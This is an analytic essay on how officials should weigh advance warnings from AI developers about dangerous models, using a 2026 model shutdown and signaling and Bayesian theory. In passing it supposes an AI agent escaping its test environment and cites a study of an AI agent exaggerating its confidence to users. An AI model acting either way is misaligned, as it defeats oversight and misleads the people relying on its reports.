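# How far advance warnings about dangerous AI releases are believed

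## Who warns whom, and what it means to believe a warning

Companies that build advanced AI models, along with their business partners and rivals, sometimes tell a government or one another that a model is dangerous. Such a message is an advance warning if it comes before harm occurs or spreads. In a routine notice, the sender announces a release without claiming that it is unusually dangerous.

Anthropic notified officials in Washington several times that it planned to release its model Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On June 11 Amazon, a partner of Anthropic and one of its largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and at least five other companies also called officials. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.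 on June 12.

This case shows little about whom officials believe. Anthropic's notices did not claim any unusual danger, so they gave officials no warning to believe or doubt. And a shutdown is weak evidence of what the people who ordered it thought. Whether a warning was true, whether the receiver believed it and whether anyone acted on it are separate questions.

### Senders and what they stand to gain

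A developer that warns about its own coming model knows more about it than any outsider does, but outsiders can still check a fair amount. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could tell its home government before training begins, including the dates of the training run, the computing power it will use, a description of the dataset and the capability the company expects. These details ought to fit together, because researchers have found regular relations ("scaling laws") between what goes into a model and how well it performs. Belfield argues that if they do fit, others can have more confidence in each of them, and if they do not, a government has grounds for further questions. A careful developer could still pass this check by supplying false details that agree with each other.

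Once a model exists, a government institute can test it before its general release. This is called pre-deployment evaluation. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then see what the model can do without its full safeguards.

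Competitors can use release dates and computing budgets to estimate roughly how strong a model will be and what it cost, so Belfield expects companies to be wary of publishing them. A developer that calls its own model dangerous also risks delay, but it may benefit because a model that frightens people can also impress them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) quotes Ronald Lewis, of the security company Black Duck, who thinks that taking part in government testing signals responsibility and also stimulates demand in a market driven partly by fear. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) recounts a blunter charge from October 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company stokes fear to obtain rules that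 suit it. An official who shares that view will treat a warning from Anthropic as lobbying. The developer can answer the suspicion by holding the model back and forgoing the sales. Economists call an act a costly signal if only a sender with a true warning can bear the loss it brings.

When a developer reports an incident of its own, most of the evidence is in its logs. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks without step-by-step prompting, has broken out of its test environment. The receiver can ask the victim if the agent attacked an outside company, but can check almost nothing without the developer's help if the agent stayed on the developer's machines. The developer risks lawsuits, penalties and the loss of its customers' trust, so it has little reason to invent an incident and good reason to report late or play it down. A sensible receiver will therefore mostly accept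 that something happened and worry about what the report leaves out.

Developers also take some risk by staying silent. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force, told developers to report incidents and declared that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing, including notifying the government. An incident report counts as an advance warning only if harm could still spread, for instance because other developers' agents might do the same thing.

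A firm that warns about another firm's model is often reporting a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. This claim is unusually easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the same prompts and read the output. It is harder to establish how serious the jailbreak is. To judge that, the receiver needs to know whether it is universal (opens a wide range of harmful uses) or narrow (opens few), and whether other models on the market would give the same answers without a jailbreak.

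A company's motives for warning about another company depend on the relationship between them. A competitor gains if the government slows the other company down. Amazon, however, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, so it stood to lose if its warning hurt Anthropic. This is evidence that Amazon was sincere, but not that it was right, since a sincere researcher can still overrate a finding.

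Warnings from one state to a rival state are the hardest to check. The receiver cannot test the sender's model or demand its documents, so it has to rely on intelligence. It also knows that the sender may want it to slow down. On its own, such a warning is close to cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. The sender can make the warning more believable by describing a danger that the rival's engineers can reproduce on their own models, but this reveals something about the sender's own capabilities or lapses.

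Individual employees are a separate category. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, in which staff at both companies worried that their executives would put profit ahead of safety. These employees have inside knowledge and may risk their careers by speaking. Anonymity lowers that risk but makes it harder for officials to judge who is speaking and how much they know.

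### Receivers and what they can do

In the United States, warnings usually go first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. NIST describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. When it receives a warning, CAISI can bring in specialists from other agencies and, if the developer cooperates, test the model. It cannot block a release, and SecureWorld notes that it lacks permanent legal standing.

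CAISI's position weakened during 2026. A November Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, describes a center with $10 million a year, a new name (CAISSI), no permanent director and no recent published research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in the story fear that politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. A company that warns CAISI's technical staff now has to expect that political staff may hear of the warning too.

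Elsewhere in the US government, the Commerce Department can restrict access to models through export controls. In the Fable 5 case, Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use the model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Under Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier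 AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its budget is roughly eight times CAISI's, based on Associated Press figures, but like CAISI it can only report what it finds and press for changes.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a firmer legal basis. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model, and ask its provider to restrict or recall it. It can fine a provider that refuses.

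US state agencies mostly receive reports. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties against companies that fail to report them. Neither office runs a testing programme like CAISI's.

Rival developers have no authority over the sender, but they can try a reported technique on their own models the same day, fix any problems they find and postpone their own releases.

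### Belief and action

A warning is credible to the extent that it raises the receiver's estimate of the probability that the danger is real. If an official puts the chance at 1 percent before a phone call and 6 percent after it, she has given the caller a lot of weight, even though she still thinks the caller is probably wrong.

Whether she should act depends on her action threshold, the probability of danger above which she expects to lose less by acting than by waiting. Suppose that taking a model offline causes a loss of *C* whether or not it is dangerous, that leaving a dangerous model online causes a loss of *L*, and that a shutdown prevents all of the harm. If *p* is the probability of danger, waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If *L* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is 5 percent. The official at 6 percent should then act,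 even though she thinks the warning has a 94 percent chance of being wrong.

The receiver's threshold for acting on a warning depends on which losses it counts. A shutdown mainly hurts the developer and its customers, so an agency that ignores their losses will have a low threshold and may pull models on slight evidence. Anthropic made roughly this complaint in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that the government's standard would essentially halt new releases if it applied to every company.

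A false alarm is a warning about a danger that did not exist, and a miss is a real danger that nobody warned about. A warning that led someone to avert a real danger is not a false alarm, but the two look the same from outside because nothing happens in either case. Sender and receiver can also agree on the facts but disagree about the danger. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to the security of cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This is a rare public statement of what a receiver believes, and it concerns how urgent the threat is, so someone could accept all of the discoveries and still agree with it.

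Belief and action combine in four ways, and each can occur with a true warning or a false one.

| | Receiver acts | Receiver does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver believes the warning** | It thinks the danger is probably real and restricts the model | It lacks the power to act, or acting would cost it more than the harm |
| **Receiver doubts the warning** | Waiting is too risky, or it wanted to act anyway | It sets the warning aside |

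An outsider can usually tell which column a case belongs in but has to guess the row. The Fable 5 shutdown belongs in the left column, but Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the model's launch. If so, some officials may have used Amazon's call as an opportunity to do what they already wanted to do. Cases in the right column are just as hard to place. If CAISI had believed a warning but been unable to stop the release, the public would have seen the same thing as if CAISI had dismissed the warning.

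### Why the evidence is limited

Most of the messages that could settle such questions stay private. Amazon's spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions". In August 2026 the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but it did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Lutnick gave no basis in his letter for the restrictions on Fable 5, and Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

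There are also very few cases. Herrera and Nolan describe the Fable 5 order as the first time the US government explicitly stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model. Any general claim about what leads officials to act on such a warning therefore starts from a single episode, which had unusual features, including the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic.

Nearly every account of that episode comes from somebody with a stake in it. Anthropic's side said that officials did not object to the planned release, while a source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness". Reuters relied on one unnamed person for its account of the role Amazon's chief executive played, in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. The origin of the warning is also in dispute. Financial Express'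 *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and adds that it remains unclear whether Amazon was testing on its own initiative. This affects how much weight the warning deserved, because a firm that volunteers an accusation can choose its target and timing more freely than one that answers a question.

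The public record probably overstates how often warnings lead to action. A warning that gets a model taken offline makes news around the world, while one that an official doubts and files away becomes news only if harm follows and somebody talks. Nobody outside the agencies and companies involved can say how large the overstatement is.

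## Theory: when a warning from an interested party carries information

Because there are so few real cases to learn from, this section first asks how far an official should believe a warning from a company that may gain if she does. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with simple games between a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act. Their answers depend mainly on how much the sender would lose by lying, but also on what the receiver can check and who else is listening.

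### When talk is free

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk, in which the sender can lie without penalty and the receiver cannot check the message. In its model, the sender knows the facts and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects both. If their interests differ, the sender cannot convey everything it knows, however it words the message. At most, it can divide the possibilities into ranges and tell the receiver which one contains the truth. The further apart their interests are, the fewer ranges there can be, until only one remains and the message conveys nothing.

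A standard numerical example shows why. Suppose the danger of a model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the official wants restrictions to equal the danger. The developer wants restrictions that are stricter by 0.1, perhaps because strict rules keep smaller rivals out. If the official took every report at face value, a developer whose model has a danger of 0.2 would report 0.3, so she cannot rely on exact reports. She can still rely on the developer to say whether the danger is below or above 0.3. If it says "below", she sets restrictions at 0.15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", she sets them at 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 would like restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Developers with less dangerous models therefore prefer 0.15 and those with more dangerous models prefer 0.65, so none of them gains by lying. If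 the developer wants restrictions stricter by 0.2, the cutoff between the two reports falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If it wants them stricter by 0.25, the cutoff reaches zero and the official learns nothing.

The two blocks differ greatly in size. If a developer likes to look dangerous, its reassurance covers only a small part of the scale, while its warning covers most of it and so is less precise. If the developer instead wants looser restrictions than the official does, its warning is the more precise message. The official therefore needs to know the direction of the developer's bias before she can interpret its messages.

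AI developers have incentives both to understate and to overstate the danger of their models. A warning can block a launch, but a frightening model can also win them customers and favourable rules. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access to its model Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) finds self-interest in this decision, since companies like to look responsible and a delay slows the rivals that copy them. Crawford and Sobel assume that the receiver knows exactly how far the sender's interests differ from hers. An official dealing with an AI company doesn't know this, and the difference can change within weeks, since a firm may want to look formidable while it raises money and harmless just before a release.

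Talk alone can also fail to inform officials even when their interests are fairly close to developers'. If officials have decided to ignore whatever developers tell them, developers have no reason to choose their words carefully, and officials are then right to ignore them, so neither side has a reason to change. David Sacks's charge of fear-mongering could have this effect on Anthropic's warnings if enough officials accepted it.

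Complete trust is unstable too. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task before the user decides whether to delegate it. They prove that fully honest reporting cannot last in this game, because a user who assumes honesty takes a failed task for an honest mistake, so the agent can exaggerate safely. The same reasoning applies to warnings from companies, because an official who never suspects a developer of exaggerating will attribute every false alarm to honest error.

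In practice, lying usually carries a penalty, since it can bring lawsuits or embarrass the staff who know better. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a penalty to the game and finds that the sender exaggerates. A receiver who expects the exaggeration can correct for it and recover some of the truth. She cannot do this at the top of the scale, where senders with different information all use the strongest language available. Officials face the same problem when developers describe several models in a row as potentially catastrophic, because the developers have no stronger word for the next model.

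### Warnings backed by a loss

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gave economists the standard account of how an act can persuade people who would not believe a claim alone. In his example, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree. A degree can therefore show ability even if the applicant learned nothing useful at university. If degrees were equally hard for everyone to get, less able people would get one whenever able people did, and a degree would not show ability.

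A developer can try something similar by withholding the model it warns about. Suppose a believed warning is worth 8 to the developer in publicity, investment and influence over rules. Withholding a safe model costs it 10 in lost sales. Withholding a dangerous one costs only 2, because releasing it would also have brought losses. A developer with a dangerous model then gains 6 by warning (8 minus 2), while one with a safe model would lose 2 (8 minus 10). Only the first developer warns, so an official who sees a developer warn and withhold can conclude that the model is dangerous.

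Now suppose that the developer is short of computing power and would have had to delay the safe model anyway. Withholding it costs only 3, and the developer gains 5 by warning about a danger that isn't there. Both kinds of developer now warn, and an official who hears the warning knows no more than she did before. (Some people made this complaint about Mythos Preview.)

The official usually won't know whether a developer is short of computing power. Suppose she thinks 2 percent of new models are dangerous and one developer in five is short of computing power. Out of 1,000 developers, 20 have dangerous models and warn. Of the 980 with safe models, 196 are short of computing power and also warn. A warning therefore raises her estimate from 2 percent to about 9 percent (20 out of 216). This is far from proof, but it exceeds the 5 percent action threshold from the earlier shutdown example, so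 she should act on it. If every developer were short of computing power, they would all warn, so her estimate would stay at 2 percent and she would leave the model alone.

An official who wants to judge a warning should find out what the developer gave up compared with what it would have done anyway. A company that sells access to selected partners while it keeps a model from the public gives up less than one that sells nothing. A company that limits a release because it was told to may show nothing about its own beliefs. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI's limited release of its GPT-5.6 models reportedly came at the US government's request. If so, the restriction is evidence of what officials thought, and an outsider would be wrong to treat it as a sacrifice OpenAI made to back its own warning.

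The more publicity and political influence companies gain from having frightening models, the more they need to give up before a warning carries information. If a believed warning were worth 12 instead of 8, a developer with plenty of computing power would gain 2 by withholding a safe model.

Two assumptions in this example are doubtful for AI firms. The first is that withholding a dangerous model costs the developer little, which is true only if the developer expects to pay for much of the harm the model would cause. Suppose releasing the dangerous model would earn the developer 10 and cause a loss of 8, of which outsiders would bear 7. Withholding the model would then cost the developer 9, more than the 8 that a believed warning is worth. The developer therefore stays silent, as does the developer with the safe model, and the result is a miss. Stronger liability would make true warnings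 more common, because the developer would lose less by withholding a dangerous model.

The other assumption is that the developer knows whether its model is dangerous. The developer may be wrong, and a costly signal can show only what the sender believes. If half of the models that developers sincerely consider dangerous are safe, an official who is fully convinced by a developer's sacrifice that the warning is sincere should still put the probability of danger at 50 percent.

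Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that companies can easily signal good intentions without changing how they behave, but that signals requiring sacrifice may be incompatible with competitive success. A developer that gives up revenue whenever it has doubts could fall behind rivals that don't, and officials would then hear mostly from the rivals.

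### Four ways to pay

Withholding a model is one of several ways to put something at stake. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), a paper on how states try to convince each other they will fight. A state can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or it can tie its hands with a public threat, which hurts the state only if it backs down. In Fearon's game, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely because a leader who has made a public threat finds it hard to retreat.

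A warning, unlike a threat, is a claim about a fact. But a developer can still tie its hands by promising not to release any model that fails a certain test. If it later announces that a model has failed, it has to give up the release, so the announcement is no longer cheap talk. The drawback is similar to Fearon's, since the developer may have to shelve a model even after its engineers have come to think the test was wrong.

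Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied a fuller list to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The list adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's pair. Patell and Guest, in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), trace this four-way division to Quek (2021).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What a developer that warns could do |
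|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens later | Pay for a large programme of outside tests |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | Promise in public to keep the model offline until a named tester clears it |
| Installment cost | Bit by bit in the future | Give up sales each month, or host inspectors for years |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it can earn some of the money back | Build stronger safeguards, which pay off if they prevent a real harm |

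Spence's condition still applies to all four. If outside tests cost the same for a safe model as for a dangerous one, then however much a developer spends on them, the spending alone does not show which it has. The test results might, but they are a different kind of evidence. Reducible costs look better in this respect, because a developer with a dangerous model recovers some of its money when the safeguards work, while a bluffing developer has no danger to protect against. But safeguards also help to sell safe models, so the bluffing developer may recover some of its money too.

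A tied-hands commitment works only if somebody punishes the sender for breaking it. Anthropic used to have a policy of pausing development when its internal reviews classified a model as dangerous. It ended the policy in February 2026, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments, citing competitive pressure* (2026). While the policy stood, officials had some reason to take a finding of danger seriously because it would have stopped Anthropic's own work, but Anthropic had written the policy and could change it.

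Patell and Guest identify two problems that help explain why such promises fail. They write about the United States, which might want to reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but companies face similar problems. First, the gains from breaking a promise can outgrow the penalty. A loss of reputation that deters a company when a model is worth $1 billion may not deter it when the model is worth $100 billion. Second, the sender can change. A new chief executive may not share the old one's fears, and the same person may think differently once the gains are within reach.

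They also doubt that voters would punish a government for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries if their own country gained from it. An AI company's customers and investors are in a similar position, because they benefit when the company releases a better model. A promise to a government that can impose a fine therefore binds a company more strongly than a promise to its customers or investors.

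### The dispute over *Decoding Intentions*

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of how private companies signal. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the tests behind it. Researchers received the card well, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the company had launched ChatGPT four months earlier. Competitors hurried to catch up after that launch, and Google created a fast track through its internal safety reviews. OpenAI had not meant the launch as a signal of its priorities. Rosenstock writes more generally that companies don't get to choose which of their actions others treat as signals.

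The paper judged Anthropic more favorably. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something comparable, and the paper took this as showing a "willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur (quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*). It classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic could not recover the business it had given up.

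This reading is plausible, but the delay is weaker evidence than it looks. A young company with no fears about safety might also have waited because it lacked staff, computing power or confidence that anyone would pay for a chatbot. The timing of Claude's release also has two possible explanations. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by waiting, but it also had a proven market to enter. An outsider would need to know Anthropic's commercial prospects in 2022 to tell how much it gave up by waiting.

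The comparison also caused trouble for Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reprimanded her and wrote in an email that the paper put the company at risk during an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Toner defended it as an academic paper. The Decoder, citing The New Yorker, reports that Altman then met board members one at a time to get her replaced, and that the members later compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented some of them. Altman allegedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

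OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, and Helen Toner lost her board seat. In May 2024 she said that the conflict had reached a crisis after the paper she co-wrote, but that the four directors who dismissed him had stopped believing him after years of smaller incidents (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

This episode is a good example of the paper's own subject, though it doesn't show whether the paper was right about either company. Praise for Anthropic means more when it comes from an OpenAI director, who has no obvious reason to flatter a competitor and some reason not to. Altman seems to have agreed about the effect, if not about the merits, writing in the email that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

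### Proof, and what silence means

So far the official could not see the sender's evidence, so she had to judge its motives. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered senders that can hide evidence but cannot fake it. For example, a developer might hold test results certified by an outside laboratory, which it can publish or withhold but cannot alter.

Suppose certified tests put the probability of danger at 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent for four developers' models, and each developer wants the official to think its model is safe. If all four kept quiet, she would assume the average, 9 percent. The developers at 1 and 5 percent publish because their results are better than that. She now knows that the two silent developers average 15 percent, so the developer at 10 percent publishes too. Only the developer at 20 percent stays silent, and she can work out its result.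 No law requires disclosure, but silence counts against a developer because one with good results would have published them.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this fails when the receiver does not know what evidence the sender has. Suppose there are four more developers, whose models have the same four levels of danger but no certified tests, so they have to stay silent. The developers with results of 1, 5 and 10 percent still publish, but the one with 20 percent now stays silent too. The official sees five silent developers whose average danger is about 11 percent and cannot tell which of them is hiding a result, so the developer with the worst result appears to have a danger of about 11 percent instead of 20.

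AI companies fit Dye's case better than Grossman and Milgrom's. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run, and a developer that has run twenty can publish the five that went well. Tests also cannot prove that a model is safe the way a survey can prove the size of a plot of land. If testers find no dangerous behaviour, there may be none, or they may have used the wrong prompts.

A government can make a developer's silence more informative by offering to test every developer's models, because a company that declines can no longer claim it had no way to get evidence. The US order of June 2, 2026 on voluntary testing makes a version of this offer, though Chatham House notes that lobbying reportedly shortened the testing period from 90 days. But a developer may decline for reasons unrelated to danger. Three days after the order, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts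 with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company in dispute with the government over such limits might hesitate to hand over an unreleased model, even a safe one. As long as officials think that is likely, they cannot infer much from a refusal.

The same logic applies in reverse to someone who warns about another company's model. An accuser with a working jailbreak can demonstrate it, so officials should trust the accusation less if the accuser describes the jailbreak but won't show it. The one good excuse for not showing it publicly is that publishing the prompts would let anybody misuse the model, and demonstrating a dangerous capability may teach others how to reproduce it. That excuse doesn't explain a refusal to show the prompts to a government laboratory, which can test them in private.

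### One warning, two audiences

A developer's warning often reaches investors and rivals as well as officials, and the developer may want each of them to believe something different. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker more or less truthful. In one case, a speaker whom neither audience could believe in private becomes believable when both are listening.

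The table below gives an invented example of each result. Each number is what the developer gains if an audience believes its model is dangerous. The first number in each pair applies if the model is in fact safe, and the second if it is dangerous. The developer is honest if the first number is negative and the second positive, because it then wants to warn only when the danger is real.

| Result | Gain from the regulator's belief | Gain from investors' belief | Total when both hear | Where a warning is honest |
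|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | −3, +2 | +2, +2 | −1, +4 | In public, and in private to the regulator |
| Subversion | −3, +2 | +4, +4 | +1, +6 | Only in private to the regulator |
| Mutual discipline | +3, +3 | −5, −1 | −2, +2 | Only in public |

In the first two rows, a regulator who believes a warning would help the developer secure a dangerous model, which is worth 2 to the developer, but would impose pointless restrictions on a safe one, which reduce its payoff by 3. Investors treat danger as a sign of power and pay more for it. If their enthusiasm is worth 2 to the developer, the restrictions outweigh it, so the developer warns in public only when the model is dangerous. If it is worth 4, the developer warns in public whether or not the model is dangerous, and the regulator can believe only private warnings.

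In the third row, the developer wants strict rules and its investors dislike risk. The developer would always call its model dangerous if it spoke only to the regulator, to get the rules, and would always call it safe if it spoke only to investors. When it has to tell both the same thing, the investors' reaction stops it from exaggerating. They would punish a false warning heavily (−5), but a true one does the developer little harm (−1), since they would soon have found out about the danger anyway.

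It is hard to say which row fits a given AI company. Critics who think that developers profit from frightening people are assuming the second row, so they should trust a private warning more than a public one. Anyone who suspects a company of privately lobbying for rules should prefer a warning made in front of its shareholders. The official has to estimate how investors will react, and an AI company's investors may well disagree with one another. A public warning may also reduce the developer's lead, whether or not the danger is real, because rivals who hear that a model can break into computer systems learn that such a model is possible.

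Private warnings can also leak, as Amazon's call about Fable 5 did. A developer that expects a leak will choose its words partly for the people who may read them later. In the second row, where the model is safe, the developer loses 3 by giving a false private warning and gains 4 if the warning leaks. It therefore benefits from lying only if it thinks the chance of a leak is above 75 percent. An official who can keep a secret gets more honest warnings from such a developer.

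The dispute over CSET's *Decoding Intentions* also involved a second audience, since Altman was worried about the FTC rather than the paper's academic readers. The paper itself had cautioned that signals can turn out to be costly by accident, and that officials may misread them if they lack the context to judge a technology.

Officials have one advantage over the audiences in Farrell and Gibbons's game, because they can compare what a company tells different people. If a developer privately warns CAISI that a model is dangerous and tells investors the same week that it is ready for sale, the official has good reason to ask which statement the developer's engineers would endorse.

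## Theory: how false alarms and past conduct change belief

The games in the previous section mostly dealt with a single warning, but an official often hears from the same developer more than once. She can then judge a warning partly by what happened after earlier ones, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose that 5 percent of new models are dangerous and that there are two kinds of developer. A candid developer warns about 90 percent of its dangerous models and, by mistake, about 2 percent of its safe ones. A promotional developer wants to look formidable, so it warns about 80 percent of both its dangerous and its safe models. The official thinks a developer is equally likely to be either kind.

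In a hypothetical set of 10,000 releases, half come from each kind of developer. The candid developers release 250 dangerous models and warn about 225 of them, and they also warn about 95 of their 4,750 safe models. The promotional developers release the same mix but warn about 200 dangerous models and 3,800 safe ones. Of the 4,320 warnings, 425 are true, so a warning raises the official's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to 9.8 percent. The same warning would raise her estimate to 70 percent (225 out of 320) if she knew that the developer was candid, but would leave it at 5 percent if she knew that the developer was promotional.

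If she later finds out that the model was safe, the warning was one of 3,895 false alarms, only 95 of which came from candid developers. The chance that this developer is candid then falls from 50 percent to 2.4 percent. The table gives the results for each possible history, including a miss.

| What happened with the last model | Chance that the developer is candid | Chance of danger after its next warning |
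|---|---|---|
| No history yet | 50% | 9.8% |
| The developer warned and the model was safe | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| The developer warned and the model was dangerous | 53% | 10.4% |
| The developer did not warn and the model was safe | 83% | 23.4% |
| The developer did not warn and the model was dangerous | 33% | 7.5% |

A developer gains far more credibility here by not warning about one safe model than by correctly warning about one dangerous model. Promotional developers warn about nearly everything, including most dangerous models, so a correct warning does little to distinguish them from candid developers. Silence about a safe model is stronger evidence of candor, because candid developers nearly always stay silent in that case and promotional developers seldom do.

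By the same arithmetic, after a false alarm the developer needs three safe releases without a warning before the official again thinks it is more likely than not to be candid. If it relied on true warnings instead, it would need 32 confirmed ones.

### What the example assumes

The advantage of restraint depends on how often promotional developers warn. If they warned about 20 percent of their models instead of 80, one confirmed true warning would raise the chance that a developer is candid to 82 percent, while one safe release without a warning would raise it to only 55 percent. The two raise it equally when promotional developers warn about roughly 48 percent of their models. So before an official gives a developer credit for restraint, she needs some idea of how freely the rest of the industry warns.

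She also needs to know what kind of dishonesty to look for. Suppose the developer is either candid or secretive, and a secretive developer never warns about anything. A safe release without a warning then lowers her estimate of the chance that the developer is candid from 50 to 49.5 percent, while any warning proves that it is candid. AI developers have reasons both to exaggerate danger and to hide it, but the table covers only exaggeration.

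The figure of 2 percent for honest mistakes may well be too low, because tests for dangerous capabilities are new and even careful companies disagree about what the results mean. If candid developers mistakenly warned about 20 percent of their safe models, a false alarm would still count against a developer, but the chance that the developer is candid would fall to 20 percent rather than 2.4 percent.

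The example also assumes that the share of models that are dangerous stays at 5 percent. If that share rises to 20 percent in the next generation, an official with a threshold near 20 percent has reason to act even when the warning comes from a developer that has raised a false alarm before. Nearly all of that reason comes from the higher share of dangerous models rather than from the warning. People who stop listening after a false alarm can easily miss such a rise.

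Real officials may not follow Bayes' rule. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) report that their experimental subjects seemed to use a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and misses alike.

### When the official should act

Suppose that acting on a warning does 2 units of harm but prevents 10 if the model is dangerous. The official should then act when the chance of danger is above 20 percent. That chance is 9.8 percent after a first warning and 10.4 percent after a warning from a developer whose last warning was true, so she should not act in either case. She should act only when the warning comes from a developer that earlier kept quiet about a safe model, which puts the chance at 23.4 percent. The official can therefore set aside a warning from a developer whose last warning was true without making a mistake.

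An independent test changes the official's estimate of the danger much more than the developer's history does. Suppose a government laboratory has a test that detects 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. A positive result is 18 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so it raises her estimate from 9.8 percent to 66 percent. A negative result lowers it to about 1 percent. If she waits after a first warning, her expected loss is 0.98. If she tests the model and acts only on a positive result, her expected loss is 0.37 plus the cost of the test, so the test is worth running if it costs less than about 0.6.

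A positive test also makes the developer's record matter less. A new warning plus a positive test gives 49 percent after a false alarm and 85 percent after a quiet safe release, both far above 20 percent. But a positive test without a warning also rounds to 49 percent, so the discredited developer's warning adds almost nothing to the test result, though it is a reason to test that model first.

This calculation assumes that the laboratory and the developer make mistakes independently. If the laboratory only repeats the developer's test with the same prompts, it will probably repeat the developer's errors, so a positive result should count for less.

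### Developers that manage their reputation

The promotional developer in the example doesn't plan ahead. One that did could earn officials' trust by not warning about safe models. If it gave no warning about two safe models, the official would think it 96 percent likely to be candid, and its next warning would raise her estimate of the chance of danger to 48 percent. The developer could use that warning to get a rule that hurts its rivals. If the official then learned that the warning was false, she would still think the developer 38 percent likely to be candid.

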